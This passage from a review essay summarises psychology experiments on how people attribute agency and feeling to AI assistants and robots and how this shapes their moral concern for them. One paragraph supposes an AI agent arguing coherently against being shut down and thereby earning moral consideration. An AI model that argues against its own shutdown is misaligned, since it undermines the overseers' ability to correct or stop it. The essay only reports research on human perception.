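An experiment could separate the two by giving half of a group of people with similar knowledge of AI a chatbot from 2023 and the other half one from 2026, without telling them which they had. If people rated the newer chatbot higher for planning but the same for pain, greater capability would be raising perceived agency alone. A yearly poll that asked about ChatGPT by name wouldn't work as well, because today's ChatGPT is a different system from the one Colombatto and Fleming asked about.

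## Whether agency and experience can be changed separately

An experiment like that could find a change in perceived agency alone only if people can start to see more agency in a machine without also seeing more feeling in it. Factor analysis can't show whether this is possible, because it relies on correlations. For example, a person can easily gain weight without getting taller, but a child who grows ten centimetres will almost certainly get heavier. The correlation between height and weight doesn't reveal this asymmetry. Researchers can test for a similar one by changing what people believe about a machine's agency and checking whether their ratings of its experience change, then doing the reverse.

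### An assistant called Corion

The largest test is in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, by Pauketat, Shank, Manoli and Anthis. In four experiments, 2,702 American adults from Prolific read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems and looks up information. The researchers varied Corion's autonomy and sentience. Autonomy here covers only the self-directed part of agency, such as choosing goals and acting independently, and leaves out reasoning and memory. Sentience here includes sensing as well as feeling.

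In the first experiment, participants read seven statements and a short example about Corion. The autonomous Corion could turn itself on at any time. When a breeze cooled the room, it switched itself on, dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat instead. The non-autonomous Corion stayed off until someone needed another calculation. In the second experiment, the same breeze gave a sentient Corion "intense pleasure" and left it content for a long time, while a non-sentient Corion felt nothing. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime, and they rated Corion from 0 to 100.

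| Comparison | Rise in perceived autonomy | Rise in perceived sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous or non-autonomous (254 people) | 63 points (*d* = 3.20) | 30 points (*d* = 1.30) |
| Sentient or non-sentient (256 people) | 37 points (*d* = 1.64) | 63 points (*d* = 2.91) |

Each text raised perceptions of the trait it described, but also raised perceptions of the other trait by about half as much. These side effects are very large by the usual standards.

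These effects may be somewhat inflated, because no group read a neutral description. A Corion that can never turn itself on sounds like a pocket calculator, so part of the 30-point gap could come from people denying feelings to that version rather than granting them to the autonomous one. The autonomy story also implies some sensing, since Corion must detect a breeze to respond to it. This may have raised the sentience scores directly, because one of the six sentience questions was whether Corion could "perceive with their senses".

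### What happens when people read about both traits

In the third and fourth experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, every participant read about both traits, with Corion described as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The fourth experiment described the traits without using the words "autonomy" and "sentience". The paper reports the side effects in these two experiments as shares of variance, from 2% to 5%. The table converts them to approximate values of *d*, using the paper's test statistics.

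| What participants read | Effect of autonomy on perceived sentience | Effect of sentience on perceived autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| About one trait only | 1.30 | 1.64 |
| About both traits, with labels | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| About both traits, without labels | 0.24 | 0.43 |

The side effects shrank by roughly three-quarters or more, probably because the first two experiments measured what people assume about a trait they haven't been told about, while the last two measured whether people can judge the two traits separately when told about both. They mostly can, but the task is easy, since someone who has just read that Corion has no moods or emotions only needs to remember it to give a low rating.

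The first two experiments are probably closer to ordinary life, because chatbots don't come with a list of which mental capacities they have and lack. A user who watches an AI agent choose its own next step isn't told whether it can feel, and has to infer it. The smaller side effects are still informative, because they remained even when the text had answered that question. Autonomy made Corion seem slightly more sentient, and there was no sign that the size of this effect depended on whether the text said it could feel.

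### Why feeling suggests self-direction more than the reverse

Sentience raised perceived autonomy more than autonomy raised perceived sentience in all three comparisons. The first difference could be due to chance, since 1.30 and 1.64 each have a margin of error of nearly 0.3. But it would be surprising if chance also produced the same order in the larger experiments.

One explanation is that feeling seems to lead to action. Something that enjoys a cool room presumably prefers cool rooms, and something with preferences might act on them. Acting is weaker evidence of feeling, because people know plenty of machines, such as the Roomba, that run by themselves and feel nothing. It is much harder to think of something that feels but has no control over what it does. The researchers' example is organoid intelligence, a computer made from living brain tissue, which few participants can have had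 in mind.

Older work gives this explanation some support. In *Reasoning about sentience and animacy*, Weisman, Markman and Dweck (2015) studied what children and adults infer about things they can't see. According to the Corion paper, people who learned that an unseen thing had emotions or could perceive also judged that it could do things like move around independently.

The sentience text may also have implied choice. In a pilot study, 100 people ranked the capacities they associated with each word. Free will was central to autonomy, but it also came up for sentience, along with emotions and self-awareness. The label "sentience" could therefore have led readers to infer that Corion made choices. But when the researchers removed the labels, the effect of sentience on perceived autonomy hardly changed, so the word can't be the main cause, at least when people read about both traits.

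The description of the sentient Corion could still imply choice without using the word. It gave Corion "unlimited sensing capacities" and a wide range of moods, which makes it sound like a person, and people make choices. A better test would describe an assistant with much simpler feelings, such as only warmth and cold. But the autonomy text was also biased, because it mentioned a breeze that Corion must have sensed, which should have strengthened the inference from autonomy to feeling. So I would put more weight on the first explanation, although these experiments can't rule out the second.

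The researchers also combined all four experiments in a meta-analysis, averaging 42 effects across seven outcomes. Sentience had an average effect of 0.90 and autonomy 0.70, and they concluded that sentience is more influential. The measure of general mind perception makes this comparison a little unfair to autonomy. It is a six-item scale from earlier work on robots, covering emotional capacities such as having feelings and cognitive ones such as thinking analytically. The sentience text explicitly described Corion as having emotions, but the autonomy text didn't mention how analytical or rational Corion was, and every version of Corion did calculations. Sentience was therefore likely to raise the score more, even if neither trait is more fundamental in people's thinking.

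### Moral consideration and threat

After rating Corion, participants answered questions about robots and AI in general, such as whether damaging them without their consent is wrong and whether they may harm future generations. The table gives the effects on both kinds of answer. The values for the last two experiments are again conversions.

| Effect | Described alone | Both traits, with labels | Both traits, without labels |
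|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy on moral treatment | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Sentience on moral treatment | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Autonomy on perceived harm | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Sentience on perceived harm | 0.32 | Not significant | Not significant |

Both traits raised moral consideration, but only slightly, which is unsurprising because one story about one assistant shouldn't do much to change anyone's view of all AI. Sentience had the larger effect only when participants read about both traits. In the fourth experiment, either trait alone raised moral consideration, and giving Corion both did not reliably raise it further.

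The side effects matter when interpreting the results for perceived harm. In the second experiment, people saw Corion as more harmful when it was described as sentient. In the third, where the text also said whether Corion was autonomous, sentience made no significant difference, while autonomy still raised perceived harm. The researchers suggest that people in the second experiment had assumed that a sentient Corion was also autonomous, and that this worried them. This explanation fits the data well, but the third experiment also took place after ChatGPT's release, which may have changed what people feared about AI.

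Autonomy did not affect support for banning advanced AI in any of the experiments. Sentience raised support in one experiment, lowered it in the next and had no effect in the last.

### A robot's job can change one dimension alone

The clearest evidence that perceived agency and experience can be changed separately comes from *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function* (Wang and Krumhuber, 2018). The researchers gave 151 people in London short descriptions of four robots. One group read that the robots could do social jobs, such as keeping lonely people company. Another group read that they could do commercial jobs, such as helping customers in a shop. A third group read nothing about jobs.

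The robots with social jobs averaged 25.9 out of 100 for emotion, compared with 13.5 for those with commercial jobs and 11.6 for those with no stated job. Their cognition scores, which covered self-control, analytical thinking and rationality, did not differ significantly (68.3, 68.5 and 64.6, in the same order). A second version, in which 50 people each rated all three kinds of robot, showed the same pattern.

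In the next study, 172 people saw photographs of robots' heads and shoulders. Accompanying text said that experts predicted a robot would have high or low social value, or high or low economic value. Each participant also rated one robot without a prediction.

| Prediction | Emotion | Cognition |
|---|---|---|
| High social value | 36.9 | 60.0 |
| Low social value | 26.9 | 60.1 |
| None (social group) | 24.7 | 57.2 |
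| High economic value | 24.1 | 59.1 |
| Low economic value | 23.0 | 51.3 |
| None (economic group) | 21.9 | 60.1 |

High social value raised perceived emotion by about 12 points without changing perceived cognition, while low economic value lowered perceived cognition by about 9 points without changing perceived emotion. Together, these results are stronger evidence that the two can be changed separately than either would be alone. If only perceived emotion had changed, perceived cognition might simply have been harder to change.

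High economic value didn't raise the cognition people attributed to robots, probably because people already assume robots are built for efficient work. Low economic value lowered it, but this may just be because an unprofitable robot sounds badly made.

People may also have taken "being emotional" to mean showing emotion, which a companion robot would need to do. Wang and Krumhuber's final study helps check this. They asked 110 people how much pain and sadness each robot would feel if it got an electric shock. The robot with high social value averaged 3.62 out of 7, and the other three averaged between 2.29 and 2.43. So the effect extends to pain, at least when researchers ask people to imagine it.

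Participants also rated how willing they were to sacrifice each robot to spare the others. They were least willing to sacrifice the robot with high social value (2.95), followed by the one with high economic value (3.60), and were much more willing to sacrifice the two low-value robots (about 5.5). They saw no more feeling in the robot with high economic value than in the low-value ones, so they evidently protected it for some reason other than its feelings.

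The text about Corion's sentience also affected how autonomous it seemed, but giving these robots a social role didn't affect their perceived cognition. The size of the change may partly explain the difference, since a job description moved emotion ratings by 10 or 12 points and the sentience text moved sentience ratings by 63. The two papers also measured different parts of agency. Corion's autonomy was about choosing goals and acting on them, which something with feelings might well do. The robots' cognition was about being rational and analytical, and few people think having feelings makes anyone more rational.

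### A companion video raises both

Some messages change perceived agency and perceived experience together. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, randomly assigned the 470 people whose ratings were discussed earlier to watch one of three videos or none. All the videos were under five minutes and had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how language models learn from data. One presented the models as machines that predict the next word, one as tools for tasks such as summarising text, and one as companions. The companion video compared talking to a language model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you".

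| Capacities (rated 1 to 7) | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by 0.53 points each. The overall effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned. A social role therefore raised cognitive ratings here, unlike in the robot studies. But the video also spent several minutes describing a capable and attentive conversation partner, which gave viewers reasons to raise both ratings. The result therefore doesn't show that one change caused the other.

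Whether the effect looks selective depends on how researchers group the capacities. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues analysed the same ratings using body, heart and mind, and found no reliable difference between the three groups. Their body group put hunger and tiredness together with intentions and thoughts. Almost nobody changed their rating of hunger, but averaging it with capacities whose ratings did change hid the contrast.

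The machine video explained that the models only predict words, but it didn't noticeably lower anyone's ratings. Most viewers may already have thought of the models as machines.

A follow-up nine months later with 604 new people found the same effect of the companion video. But it covered only ten capacities, and the five "emotional" ones were free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness, none of which is a feeling. The follow-up therefore confirms that the video makes language models seem to have more of an inner life, but not that it makes them seem more able to feel joy or pain.

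The follow-up also offers weak evidence that cognitive ratings can fall without emotional ratings falling too. Participants answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta, whose answers were wrong half the time and contradicted themselves half the time. Some rated language models before this task and others afterwards. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who did the task first gave lower cognitive ratings (5.41 instead of 5.83), and the tool group showed a similar drop. The task had no detectable effect on emotional ratings, which makes sense because a wrong answer about scuba diving is a reason to doubt a model's knowledge but is little evidence about its inner life. However, emotional ratings were already near the bottom of the scale and had little room to fall, and the task had no significant effect on cognitive ratings across all four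 groups combined.

### Descriptions and behaviour

A machine's manner can also affect the two dimensions differently. Cucciniello, Sangiovanni and colleagues (2023), in *Mind Perception in HRI*, showed people videos of the humanoid robot Pepper giving a man a concentration test. In one comparison, 43 people watched an authoritarian Pepper, which stared at the man and told him time was running out, and a neutral Pepper, which gave no feedback. They chose which version seemed to have more of each of the 18 capacities from the 2007 survey.

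On average, people chose the authoritarian robot over the neutral one for 6.3 of the 11 experience capacities and 3.7 of the seven agency capacities. Only the experience result suggests a real difference, and it narrowly missed the strict threshold that the researchers had set to allow for multiple tests. Most of the robot's advantage came from personality and consciousness, for which 84% and 77% of people chose it. For pain, 63% chose the neutral robot, so the authoritarian robot's higher experience score doesn't mean that people thought it could suffer more.

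Written descriptions may also have less effect when people meet the machine. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) found that introducing a robot as having more or less of a mind influenced how people saw it in virtual settings but not in real ones. In Banks and Li's study, some participants read before their chat that the Replika companion had a mind, and others read that it had none. The two descriptions differed on both agency and experience, but the change in each rating did not differ significantly between the groups. With only 46 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, most of the evidence on separate changes comes from people reading about machines, and a real conversation gives them much more information.

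### Separable but not independent

People can tell agency and experience apart, and a well-chosen description can change one while barely changing the other. This justifies measuring them separately but not treating them as independent, because people who learn about one usually make assumptions about the other. Before their chat, Banks and Li's participants rated the agency and experience of AI in general, and the two scores correlated at .475.

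The link between perceived agency and perceived experience is a particular problem for experiments on moral concern. Suppose a researcher describes a robot as able to feel, and participants become less willing to harm it. The description probably also made the robot seem more self-directed, so the researcher can't be sure that perceived feeling caused the change.

The Corion results give a rough idea of how large this problem could be. The sentience text raised perceived sentience by 63 points and perceived autonomy by 37. In Ladak and colleagues' regression for AI systems alone, each point of experience was associated with 0.43 points of moral patiency, and each point of agency with 0.20. If those coefficients were causal and applied to Corion, the text would raise moral patiency by about 27 points through perceived experience and 7 through perceived agency. About a fifth of the effect would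 then come from perceived agency, though all of it would seem to come from perceived experience. Researchers can reduce the problem by specifying both traits in every version of the text and measuring both afterwards to check that only one has changed.

The answer also depends on which part of agency a study measures. People seem to attribute wanting and choosing together with feeling, both in the Corion experiments and in Chen and colleagues' ratings. Perceived reasoning ability seems easier to change by itself. A company could probably advertise a chatbot as better at mathematics without making it seem more able to suffer, but if it advertised the chatbot as having goals of its own, some customers would probably start to wonder what it feels.

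## How perceived feeling leads to moral concern for machines

A child drops a robot puppy and it whimpers. Her father winces, tells her to be gentle and puts it back on its cushion. The 2007 correlation between perceived experience and reluctance to harm suggests that the whimper might make the puppy seem able to feel, which leads the father to judge that his daughter could wrong it and to protect it.

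Each step can fail. Many people believe that pigs feel pain but still eat them, and many would defend a river they think feels nothing. The father may also be protecting an expensive toy, or teaching his daughter to be kind. To find out which steps hold, researchers have to change the cue and see what else changes.

Making a machine seem to feel is fairly easy. In the two experiments in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, people attributed more experience to a robot that simulated emotion, partly because they thought it could feel pain. The later steps, from perceived feeling to moral concern, are harder to establish.

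### Sacrificing a robot to save people

In a study described in LMU's *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), Sari Nijssen, Markus Paulus and their colleagues asked people whether they would put one individual at risk to save a group of injured humans. The individual was a human, a human-looking robot or an obviously mechanical robot. Some participants first read a neutral story about the robot, and others read one that made it seem human. People were more willing to sacrifice robots than humans, but less willing to sacrifice a robot if it looked human or the story humanised it. LMU reports, without giving a figure, that many of those who read about a robot's emotions would rather have sacrificed the injured people.

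The humanising story in *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019) gave the robot thoughts of its own as well as pain and emotions, so either agency or experience could have protected it. A second experiment, described in *Caring About Robots* (2019), separated the two. One story gave the robot the ability to act on its own initiative, another gave it feelings, and the feelings had the larger effect. Since the dilemma stayed the same and only the story changed, this is good evidence that descriptions of feeling affect what people are willing to do to a robot, at least hypothetically.

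As with Corion, though, the story about feelings may also have made the robot seem more self-directed, which could explain part of its advantage.

In another experiment, by Lee and colleagues, participants gave more moral consideration to robots described as able to feel, but not to robots described as able to think and reflect (reported in Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024, *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*).

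Participants can also spare a sympathetic robot in a story for the same reason readers want a novel's hero to survive, and they give up nothing by doing so.

### Eleven features compared

Ladak, Harris and Anthis studied which features of an AI most affect people's moral concern for it. They used a conjoint experiment, a market research method in which people choose between products whose features vary at random, but replaced the products with imaginary AIs. Each of 1,163 Americans saw 13 pairs of AIs and chose the one in each pair that it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each description covered seven of 11 features, usually at one of three levels: "Not at all", "Somewhat" or "To a great extent".

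The table gives the effect of each feature on an AI's chance of being the participant's choice, comparing the highest level with the lowest.

| Feature | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Human-like body rather than none | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
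| Uses human language | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Purpose is companionship rather than business | 9.9 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |
| Intelligent "to a great extent" rather than "somewhat" | 8.4 |

An effect of 22.1 points is big for one item in a list of seven. It means that people chose very emotional AIs about 61% of the time, but still chose unemotional ones about 39% of the time.

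Emotion expression had one of the largest effects, as the proposed chain predicts. But avoiding damage, which hints at pain more directly, had only about half the effect, and the largest effect came from moral judgment, which the 2007 survey grouped under agency. The researchers suggest that people find AI threatening and reserve their concern for machines that mean well. Emotion expression fits this explanation too, because an AI that shows emotion may seem friendly as well as sentient. Testing an AI that expressed only rage would help separate the two explanations, but the descriptions didn't specify which emotions the AIs expressed.

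The results also don't show whether the cue affects moral judgment through perceived experience. The researchers deliberately wrote that an AI "expresses" emotions, not that it feels them, because some people think machines can't feel. They also didn't ask participants how much they thought each imaginary AI felt.

When every feature is measured from "somewhat" to "to a great extent", emotion expression adds 12.0 points, intelligence 8.4, emotion recognition 7.5 and autonomy 4.4. Intelligence looks weakest in the table only because its lowest level was "somewhat".

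Participants had to choose one AI from every pair, even if they thought that harming either would be fine. The percentages therefore show which AIs people would protect first, but do not measure how much they care about any of them.

### Eating a robot

Shimoyama, Kume and colleagues (2026), in *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, tested the link between perceived feeling and moral concern with a robot made of gelatin, sugar and apple juice. It had thin arms, eyes drawn in edible ink, and two internal chambers that made it sway when filled with air. The researchers showed 1,094 Japanese adults two videos. In one, the robot gave someone sensible advice in a low male voice. In the other, it made baby noises, acted pleased by a bell and acted frightened by an inflating toy.

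Participants rated both robots on the 18 capacities from the 2007 survey. They also rated how much they would want to avoid eating each robot and how guilty they would feel if they had to eat it.

| Median score | Adviser | Baby |
|---|---|---|
| Agency (standardised) | 0.52 | −0.45 |
| Experience (standardised) | −0.40 | 0.27 |
| Reluctance to eat (1 to 7) | 5 | 5 |
| Guilt (1 to 7) | 4 | 4 |

The videos changed perceived mind as the researchers intended, but had almost no effect on the other measures. Reluctance was slightly higher for the adviser, the robot with less perceived experience, and guilt didn't differ significantly. These results fit poorly with the chain, which predicts more guilt about eating the baby robot.

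The result is less of a problem than it looks, because the adviser had more agency and the baby had more experience. If agency and experience both make people feel guilty, the two effects would partly cancel out. A silent, motionless jelly would have been a better comparison. The researchers mention an earlier study in which people could feel guilty about eating an edible robot because it moved.

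The paper's abstract also reports no significant relationship between perceived mind and either reluctance or guilt, but the researchers only tested whether agency and experience correlated differently with each. Guilt correlated at .185 with experience and .138 with agency, and reluctance at .085 and .089. With 1,094 people, a correlation above about .06 is normally significant, so all four are probably real, but they are tiny. Perceived experience accounts for about 3% of the variation in guilt.

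Shimoyama and colleagues suggest that disgust and the strangeness of the food may have outweighed any moral feeling. They also point to the meat paradox, in which people who care about animals play down the minds of the ones they eat. There is a simpler possibility. Every participant had just watched a video of the robot's ingredients going into a mould, so they may have rated it high for fear because it acted frightened, without believing it felt fear.

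### What people do to real robots

Outside questionnaires, the evidence is mixed. *Why Care About Robots?* (2018) describes an experiment by Kate Darling, who studies how people relate to robots. Participants watched small robot bugs for a while and then had to smash them. They hesitated significantly more if the experimenter had given the bug a personal name or a lifelike backstory. But people can hesitate and still smash the bug, and a name could make them fond of it without making it seem able to feel.

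Pressure from an experimenter can override such hesitation. In the 1960s, Stanley Milgram told people to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. In the best-known version, about two-thirds went to the maximum. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* describes a repeat by Bartneck and colleagues with a robot in the man's place. Every participant went to the maximum of 450 volts. They may have cared less about the robot or doubted that electricity could hurt it. But Milgram's participants often continued despite being visibly distressed, so going to the maximum doesn't prove a lack of concern in either experiment.

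### Agency as a second source of moral standing

Sytsma and Machery (2012), in *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, argue that people have two independent reasons for thinking something matters morally: it can feel, or it has a complex mental life. They think this explains why philosophers are divided between those who start from suffering, such as Jeremy Bentham and later utilitarians, and those who start from rationality, such as Immanuel Kant.

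Theriault and Young summarise the experiments, in which participants judged whether it would be acceptable for humans to carry out lethal research on various beings. For monkeys, only experience affected their answers. When the research was on a newly discovered alien race, participants objected more if the aliens had agency, regardless of what they could feel. For a single alien, agency still mattered, and experience had a small effect.

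It isn't obvious why the answer should change between monkeys and aliens. People may see an intelligent race as having a civilisation to respect, and a lone captive as someone who might suffer. Theriault and Young give a historical parallel. In a debate at Valladolid in 1550–51 over whether Spain could enslave the indigenous people of the Americas, the two sides argued about whether those people were civilised, not whether they could feel pain.

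AI may be closer to the aliens than to the monkeys, since it is unfamiliar and its most obvious abilities are intellectual. The results for machines are mixed. Feeling mattered more than agency in Nijssen's second experiment, in Lee's, and in Ladak and colleagues' 2025 regressions, but autonomy alone was enough to raise moral consideration in the Corion study. Ladak, Harris and Anthis also cite a study by Bartneck and colleagues in which people told to destroy a robot did so less vigorously if it was intelligent.

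Theriault and Young suggest that we take a rational being's goals seriously, so if it complained about its treatment, we would owe it a remedy or a reason. We would not owe either to a child who calls broccoli mistreatment. On this account, an AI agent that argued coherently against being shut down could receive some moral concern without seeming to feel anything, although it would probably also seem to feel something.

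### Harmful intentions

People tend to care more about a rabbit than a snake, though the two may seem equally able to feel pain. *Cruel nature* (Piazza, Landy and Goodwin, 2014) reported four studies in which people gave less moral standing to animals with a harmful disposition, regardless of how intelligent or able to feel they thought the animals were. The effect depended on the disposition itself, not on whether the animal could act on it. It came mainly from concern for human welfare, which suggests that people were judging whether the animal was a danger to us.

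The conjoint results look similar, because cooperation and moral judgment, two of the features that most raised moral concern, both suggest that an AI won't hurt anyone. But Ladak, Harris and Anthis varied how morally an AI behaved, not how harmful it was, and an AI that makes no moral judgments might still be harmless, as a calculator is.

Harmfulness may also reduce moral concern for a robot by making it seem to have less mind. Swiderska and Kuester, in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, found that people consistently attributed less mind to harmful robots than to benevolent ones. If a robot that attacks someone also seems less able to feel, it could lose moral concern both for that reason and because it is harmful. Piazza and colleagues could separate disposition from perceived feeling in animals, and a similar study of machines would need to measure both.

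### Relationships instead of capacities

The philosopher David Gunkel argues that moral status arises from how we respond to another being when we meet it. He and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh reject the idea that we first work out what a robot can feel and then decide whether it matters. In one of Coeckelbergh's arguments, a robot can have indirect moral standing because a person, who has moral standing, has become attached to it.

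Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (2021), in *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, tested both ideas in experiments with AI-generated art. In the first, 140 people priced ten pictures and rated the mind of the AI system that had made them. Half did the ratings first and half did the pricing first. If engaging with the art creates moral standing, those who priced the pictures first should have given higher ratings. Their average rating for experience was higher, at 0.42 compared with 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 4, but the difference was not statistically significant.

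In the second experiment, 263 people also saw what others had supposedly thought the pictures were worth. The researchers had tripled the true figures for some participants and divided them by three for others. Participants then rated the system on six statements, including that it "deserves protection" and "can have rights". The inflated prices made people value the pictures more but did not raise the system's moral status. They seemed to lower its perceived agency, which averaged 1.31 in this group, compared with 1.86 among people who rated the system before seeing any pictures.

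This is a weak test of the relational view, as Lima and colleagues largely acknowledge. Pricing ten pictures barely counts as a relationship, and the experiments could reliably detect only effects of medium size or larger. No experiment could refute Gunkel's main claim, because it is about what ought to give a machine moral status.

Companion chatbots are a fairer test. Ladak, Harris and Anthis mention a study in which Replika users felt guilty about causing the chatbot's "death" by deleting the app, and about not giving it enough emotional support. These users had some kind of relationship with the chatbot, but their worry about its emotional needs suggests that they also saw feelings in it. Either the relationship or the perceived feelings could explain their guilt.

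### Why concern exceeds perceived experience

People express more moral concern for AI than its perceived experience seems to justify. In Ladak and colleagues' rating study, the lowest moral patiency score for an AI system (18.41, for the Roomba) was higher than the highest experience score (16.87, for the robot puppy Jennie). The art system in Lima and colleagues' study averaged 1.17 out of 4 for moral status and 0.28 for experience.

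Some of this gap comes from the higher baseline of the moral scales. If the rock's 11.74 for moral patiency and the plate's 3.64 for experience are the real zero points, Jennie's gap shrinks from 19 points to 11 and the Roomba's from 14 to 5. This correction is rough because a few people may sincerely object to smashing rocks. There's also no reason to expect the two scores to match. Someone might think a fish feels a tenth of the pain a person does and still consider torturing it very wrong.

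Perceived agency probably accounts for a little more. If Ladak and colleagues' regression coefficient for agency reflected a causal effect, Jennie's agency score would add about 4 points to its moral patiency.

The supplementary analysis in the rating study counted against property as an explanation, although it is a more obvious one, and a follow-up to the conjoint experiment also suggests that property isn't the reason. Ladak, Harris and Anthis asked 20 new people to explain their choices, and most of the reasons were about the AIs themselves. Almost half of the 20 had picked AIs that seemed more human.

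People also count verbal attacks as harm to a robot, even though these cost its owner nothing. In *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, participants who mostly had little familiarity with social robots described what harming one would involve. Physical attacks were the most common theme, with 131 mentions, but insults, mockery and other verbal attacks had 54. Participants may have described these verbal attacks without thinking them wrong, however.

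A third explanation is the character of the person doing the harm. According to Lima and colleagues, Darling wants society to protect social robots so that people don't learn to be cruel to one another. Someone who agrees with her could rate a robot dog's capacity for pain at zero and still say that kicking it is very wrong. Neither the rating study nor the art experiments tested this explanation. Researchers could test it by describing the same damage to the same robot, but varying whether it is caused by an engineer in a crash test or by a man who does it for fun.

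Uncertainty is another untested explanation, because neither study asked participants how sure they were. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a chatbot can suffer might rate its capacity for pain at 10 but its claim to moral concern at 40, as a precaution. Asking separately how likely the chatbot is to feel anything, and how much it would feel if it did, would show whether caution explains the higher rating.

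### Mild concern and support for rights

Moral concern can be very mild. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, tells respondents that moral consideration means mattering for one's own sake, and that "at least some" is enough. This wording excludes concern for an AI merely as someone's property, but a person could still sincerely agree that their chatbot deserves some consideration and then delete it to free up storage.

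Supporting rights for a machine goes further than feeling concern for it, because rights oblige other people to do or not do something even when it's inconvenient. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* notes that people routinely leave AI out of the group of beings whose interests they consider, yet express some concern for its welfare and rights. Ladak, Harris and Anthis cite surveys in which many people gave some support to protecting AI from cruelty and to legal rights for sentient AI. Even someone who is certain that no AI is sentient can support legal rights for sentient AI, because doing so doesn't commit them to rights for any existing machine.

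In Lima and colleagues' second experiment, people who thought the art system deserved protection also tended to think it could have rights. The researchers averaged responses to the six statements, so it isn't clear whether support for rights was lower overall. The researchers who ran the conjoint experiment asked only about the wrongness of harm, and they list rights among the things they left out.

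Some rights may have little to do with feeling. Lima and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which people only slightly opposed letting an AI system hold the copyright in its own art. Ladak, Harris and Anthis report that, in the same survey, describing AIs and robots as fully autonomous raised support for giving them rights. Copyright rewards creators for making something rather than protecting them from pain, so it would make sense for support for it to depend on perceived agency. A right not to be tortured, however, makes sense only for something that can suffer. When people are polled on whether AI should have "rights" and none are named, each respondent has to decide which kind to answer about.

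## How harming or helping a machine changes the mind people see in it

The way a machine is treated can affect whether people see feeling in it, though researchers who study moral concern for machines usually assume that people first see feeling and then decide how to treat the machine. In 2015 someone beheaded hitchBOT, a robot hitchhiking across the United States as a social experiment, and many people posted messages of sympathy. Some of them may never have wondered whether the robot could suffer until somebody attacked it. But the attack may have made the news only because people already cared about hitchBOT. Researchers can't tell from an anecdote which came first, but they can test it by having some people read about a machine under attack and others read about the same machine left unharmed.

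### Ann, George and Sharon

Ward, Olsen and Wegner reported five experiments of this kind in *The Harm-Made Mind* (2013). Live Science's *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind* describes the first, about Ann, a patient in a permanent vegetative state who couldn't feel pain. In one version, her nurse cared for her properly. In the other, the nurse unplugged her food supply every night, hoping to collect money when Ann died. Participants who read about the starvation rated Ann higher on a combined measure of awareness, agency and capacity for pain.

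The same thing happened with a corpse that a mortician violated and with George, a social robot whose caretaker stabbed its sensors with a scalpel. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, the victims also seemed more able to feel hunger, control themselves and plan for the future.

The fifth story was about Sharon, an ordinary woman whose boss physically abused her. Participants who read it saw less mind in her, and less ability to feel pain, than participants who read that the boss behaved normally. Ward and colleagues concluded that harm leads people to see more mind in things that seem to have little of it, but to dehumanise victims who clearly have a mind. They didn't establish how much mind a victim must seem to have before the effect reverses.

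Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, suggest that Ann and George may have started so near the bottom of the scale that their ratings could hardly fall, and Sharon so near the top that hers could hardly rise. Harm might therefore both raise and lower ratings for every victim, with only one of these effects visible in each case. But a lack of room to rise can't explain why Sharon's ratings fell.

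### Two repeats with the same robot

In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues repeated the George experiment twice, with 429 and 677 people. Participants read a story in which Dr Richardson either often stabs George's sensors or regularly oils its circuits. About half of each group read that George could detect and show emotions, and the rest read that it couldn't.

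In the first experiment, Richardson envied George's creator, so readers could have seen the creator as the real victim. In the second, Richardson was the creator, and he was bored with George's upkeep and knew he was harming the robot. The table shows how much participants agreed that George could feel pain, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

| Experiment and robot | Stabbed | Oiled |
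|---|---|---|
| First, shows emotions | 2.95 | 2.61 |
| First, shows no emotions | 2.09 | 1.84 |
| Second, shows emotions | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| Second, shows no emotions | 1.57 | 1.34 |

Harm raised perceived pain slightly in both experiments. The test statistics imply a *d* of about 0.24 in the first and 0.29 in the second, compared with 0.38 for the smallest effect in the 2013 paper. George's emotional abilities had a larger effect, with a *d* of about 0.6 in the first experiment and 0.8 in the second. The researchers had expected harm to matter more when George showed emotions, but found no significant evidence of this. Average perceived pain stayed below 3 even when an emotional George was stabbed, so harm mostly made people less certain that the robot felt nothing.

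Harm had almost no effect on overall perceived mind, changing it by −0.05 points in the first experiment and −0.01 in the second. Wieringa and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to separate the effect harm had by changing perceived pain from the rest of its effect.

| Effect of harm on | Through perceived pain | Apart from perceived pain |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mind, first experiment | +0.13 | −0.18 |
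| Overall mind, second experiment | +0.20 | −0.21 |
| Experience, first experiment | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Experience, second experiment | +0.25 | −0.22 |

For agency, the part of the effect that came through pain was also positive, but only +0.05 in the first experiment. The remaining part (−0.15 and −0.19) wasn't statistically significant.

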